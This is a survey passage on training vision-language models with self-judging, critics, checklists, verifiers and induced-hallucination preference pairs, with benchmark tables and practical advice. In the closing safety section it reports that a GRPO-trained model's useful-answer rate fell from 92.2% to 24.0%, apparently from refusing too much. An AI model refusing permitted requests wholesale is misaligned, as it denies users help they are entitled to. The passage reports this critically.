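### Training the judge and the writer together

Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, asked whether a model answers better once it has learned to judge. Their method, PrefMind, starts with two copies of the same Qwen3-VL model, a generator and a critic, and 39,369 pairs of responses with human preference labels. For each pair:

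1. The critic compares the two responses, explains its view and picks one.
2. The generator reads the explanation, but not the pick, and makes its own choice with its own explanation.
3. The critic reads the generator's explanation and revises its choice.
4. If the generator's choice and the critic's revised choice both match the human label, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred response.
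5. The critic compares the new version with the old one, in random order and without being told which is new. Its choice sets the generator's reward for writing.

Human labels set the rewards for the first three steps. A correct choice earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with a bonus when the discussion corrects the critic's error and a penalty when it changes the critic's correct choice to a wrong one. The new response has no human label, so the reward in the last step still comes from one copy of the model judging the other copy's text. Reinforcement learning updates both copies.

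The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks that needed a grader, and every method used the same training data. PPO, like GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.9 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| DPO on the human labels | 60.4 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| PPO | 59.2 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| GRPO | 61.3 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
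| PrefMind | 59.3 | 73.3 | 76.4 |

PrefMind did best at the two larger model sizes, but plain DPO and GRPO beat it at the smallest. The generator also became a better judge on its own, improving by 8.1, 3.3 and 4.8 percentage points at the smallest, middle and largest sizes, respectively.

The ablations, all at 4 billion parameters, are less encouraging for self-judging. When one shared model acted as both generator and critic, it judged almost as well as the separate copies (72.5% against 72.7% as generator, 74.8% against 76.9% as critic), but its answers improved by only 0.4 points instead of 2.4. Giving more weight to judging during training raised judging accuracy by over a point but made the answers improve less. PPO and GRPO produced models that judged more accurately than PrefMind's generator but gave worse answers. These results only partly support the idea that better judging leads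 to better answers, and the support is weakest when one set of weights does both jobs.

In training, the critic's choices were less accurate after its discussion with the generator than before, which means the discussion sometimes changed a correct choice to a wrong one. Revisiting failed pairs later helped, and between 21% and 35% of those attempts eventually passed the test in step 4.

PrefMind requires a second trainable model, several generations per pair and a large set of human labels. A developer who already has those labels should probably compare it with ordinary DPO first, especially for a small model.

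### Showing the judge what other tools see

Unlike the methods above, *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge new information about each image, using three vision tools: an object detector, a captioning model and a model that outlines objects. The judge, GPT-4o, uses the tools' output to score five responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the best and worst form a pair. GPT-4o then rates the pair using a second prompt, and if the rating is too low, the system revises the prompts and tries again.

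People then checked 100 judgments made with the tools and this feedback, and 100 made without them. Accuracy was 89.6% with them and 67.2% without. That is a large difference even for small samples, but the comparison changes tools and feedback at once. The training results separate the two effects. These results are average benchmark scores, which measure different things in each row.

| Application | GPT-4o alone | With tools | With tools and feedback |
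|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 56.9 | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| General image tasks | 67.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Medical images | 23.4 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| Robot control | 28.0 | 30.5 | 40.5 |

On general image tasks, the tools added about one point and the full method less than two, which is small compared with the gain in judging accuracy. Medical images improved more, but there Zhou and colleagues used the reference answer as the chosen response and took only the rejected one from the model, because they considered current medical models unable to write good enough answers. The medical result therefore supports using expert references as much as it supports using tools.

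This is no longer self-judgment, because GPT-4o gives the verdicts. A developer could instead pass the same tool output to a self-judge, which would compare text with text, much as SIMA's judge does with a reference answer. The detector's errors would still carry over into the labels.

### Letting an automatic check decide

For some questions, a program can replace the judge. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* compares this with scoring heads trained on altered captions. The largest head, on a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o. But when smaller heads chose the best of 16 captions from a Qwen3-VL model, the chosen captions contained invented objects about as often as the model's greedy captions.

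The researchers then changed only the training pairs. They labelled the model's own candidates with simple checks, using CHAIR for captions and matching against the known answer for questions. A head trained on 3,462 of these pairs chose captions with an invented object 5.1 percentage points less often than greedy decoding produced them. Its VL-RewardBench accuracy was 61.5%, lower than the 66.9% and 68.2% of the heads that did worse at choosing captions. Earlier changes to the loss, the amount of data and the training schedule had barely changed benchmark accuracy.

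This makes sense if the responses in the benchmark contain different errors from the ones the judge will label. The benchmark tests how well a judge compares other models' responses, while the developer needs it to separate this model's good answers from its bad ones. A similar mismatch appeared with two heads trained on different halves of the altered captions, which scored almost equally on Multimodal RewardBench but differed by 6.4 points on hallucination. A developer should therefore choose a judge by testing it on samples from the model whose responses it will label.

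However, the 5.1-point gain came from picking among finished captions, and the result for preference training is much weaker. Before one round of DPO, 44.6% of captions contained an invented object. Afterwards the share was 41.4% with verified pairs and 41.2% with random pairs, which were chosen without the verifier. Pairs chosen by a scoring head did best, at 39.0%. For now, the evidence supports using such a head when the model answers, which requires generating 16 candidates each time. Similarly, when Xiong and colleagues let their critic pick the best of five answers after training, it added 3.2 points on LLaVA-Wilder, almost as much as the three rounds of DPO had.

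CHAIR compares a caption with a human-made list of the objects in the photograph. The check takes almost no effort once those lists exist, but it can't detect a wrong colour or an object outside its categories. CHAIR was also the measure of success here, so part of the gain may be specific to it.

### Making the worse answer on purpose

A pair doesn't need a verdict if the developer knows how each answer came about. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinate to order. At each word, they mixed the model's probabilities with the image, $p_{\text{image}}$, and without it, $p_{\text{blind}}$:

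$$p = (1-h)\,p_{\text{image}} + h\,p_{\text{blind}}$$

Captions generated with a higher $h$ contain more invented content. For each photograph, the caption with the lower $h$ was labeled as chosen and the one with the higher $h$ as rejected. If CLIP scored the rejected caption as a better match for the image, the labels were swapped.

After one round of DPO, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 51.6% to 9.4%. On a separate set of 150 difficult images, GPT-4o's grades rose for both accuracy (6.6 to 7.7 out of 10) and coverage (6.6 to 7.8), so the model hadn't just learned to say less. These gains in grades are probably somewhat inflated, because Deng and colleagues trained many versions on different slices of the data and reported the one that scored best on those 150 images. Slices with a moderate CLIP difference between the captions tended to work best.

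Such pairs teach a model to use the image more but can't teach it to read the image better. Suppose a photograph shows three mugs and the next word the model must write is the number of mugs.

| Count | With the image | Without it | Mixed, $h = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 5% | 70% | 37.5% |
| "Three" | 35% | 20% | 27.5% |
| "Four" | 60% | 10% | 35% |

If the chosen caption comes from the first column of probabilities and the rejected one from the last, the most common pair has "four" chosen over "two". "Four" is chosen over "three" in 16.5% of pairs and the reverse happens in only 12.3%, so training would strengthen the miscount. CLIP could correct few of these labels because it is poor at counting.

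Yu and colleagues similarly object that injected errors in general diverge from the mistakes the model actually makes. The method needs few resources and no self-judgment, but Deng and colleagues tested it only on captions and for a single round.

### Writing a checklist for each question

Yu and colleagues keep the model's real mistakes but use checklists to change what the judge looks for. Several frontier models each draft a checklist for an image question, and another prompt merges the drafts so that one model's misreading is less likely to end up in the final checklist. The drafting models receive the dataset's answers only when those answers are trustworthy.

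With a checklist, the open 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL judge came within 0.1 percentage points of GPT-5.4's average on five judging tests. Training on checklist labels also improved the model, whereas training on labels based only on the outcome made it worse, so a correct final answer evidently isn't enough to make a response worth imitating.

A larger experiment tried to shorten Qwen3-VL's answers, which were too wordy. An instruction to be concise cut the model's average score on Huawei's internal benchmark from 59.5 to 52.4. Three stages of DPO on checklist-labelled concise answers raised the score to 61.0, while training on all the pairs in one stage gave 59.3. The final model scored only 1.5 points above the wordy original and did slightly worse on knowledge, but its answers were concise.

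Yu and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-VL model that they had tested as a judge, so a developer does not need an outside judge. The standard the model judges by comes from stronger models, so this is at most assisted self-judgment. The 300,000 checklists can be reused across rounds and models, but scoring takes a lot of compute because grading 32 responses three times each requires 96 judgments per prompt.

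### How large developers use self-judging

At least one large production model has been trained with self-judging. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's 2025 announcement of its text model of the same name, describes reinforcement learning in which the model acts as its own critic, grading its answers against rubrics. Moonshot limits this to work that a program can't check, such as research reports. For mathematics and coding, known solutions and unit tests set the reward, according to *Born To Be Agentic*, a news summary of the release. Moonshot also uses the model's attempts at these checkable tasks to keep updating the critic. The self-judge is therefore regularly updated with external evidence, which plain self-rewarding lacks.

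Published multimodal work from large companies relies on some outside help. ByteDance co-developed LLaVA-Critic using labels from GPT-4o, and Huawei's checklists come from frontier models. Meta's synthetic-pair method relies on outside help the least. Because models tend to favour the first response, Meta keeps only verdicts that stay the same when the order of the responses is swapped. It also reports that the judge sometimes puts style ahead of accuracy, and it leaves safety to specialised methods.

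### Matching labels to tasks

A single source of labels rarely suits every purpose, as safety results show. When Zou and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with GRPO, its rate of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 43.7% to 70.7%, but its rate of useful answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%, probably because it refused too much. PrefMind gave safe answers 50.3% of the time and useful answers 89.2% of the time.

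The suggestions below combine these results with the earlier evidence on bias. No study has compared all the options on the same model.

| Task | Suitable source of labels | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a known answer, such as counts and charts | The answer key, plus a checklist for the reasoning | A right answer can follow from a misread image |
| Naming objects in photographs | Object annotations or a separate detector | Colours, relationships and unlisted objects go unchecked |
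| Detailed image descriptions | Yes-or-no checks of each claim, by a stronger model if possible | Counting errors alone rewards leaving things out |
| Captions that ignore the image | Deliberately induced hallucinations | The model's own misreadings remain |
| Open-ended conversation about images | The self-judge, in both orders and with length control | Familiar wording can win over accuracy |
| Video description | A trained critic or a human-preference reward model | The judge may share its teacher's taste |
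| Medical images | Expert reference answers | Fluent wording can hide a clinical error |
| Safety | Human labels for both harm and usefulness | Labels for harm alone encourage blanket refusal |
| A new domain with no answers and no stronger model | A judge trained on synthetic pairs, checked against a human-labelled sample | The majority answer may be wrong |
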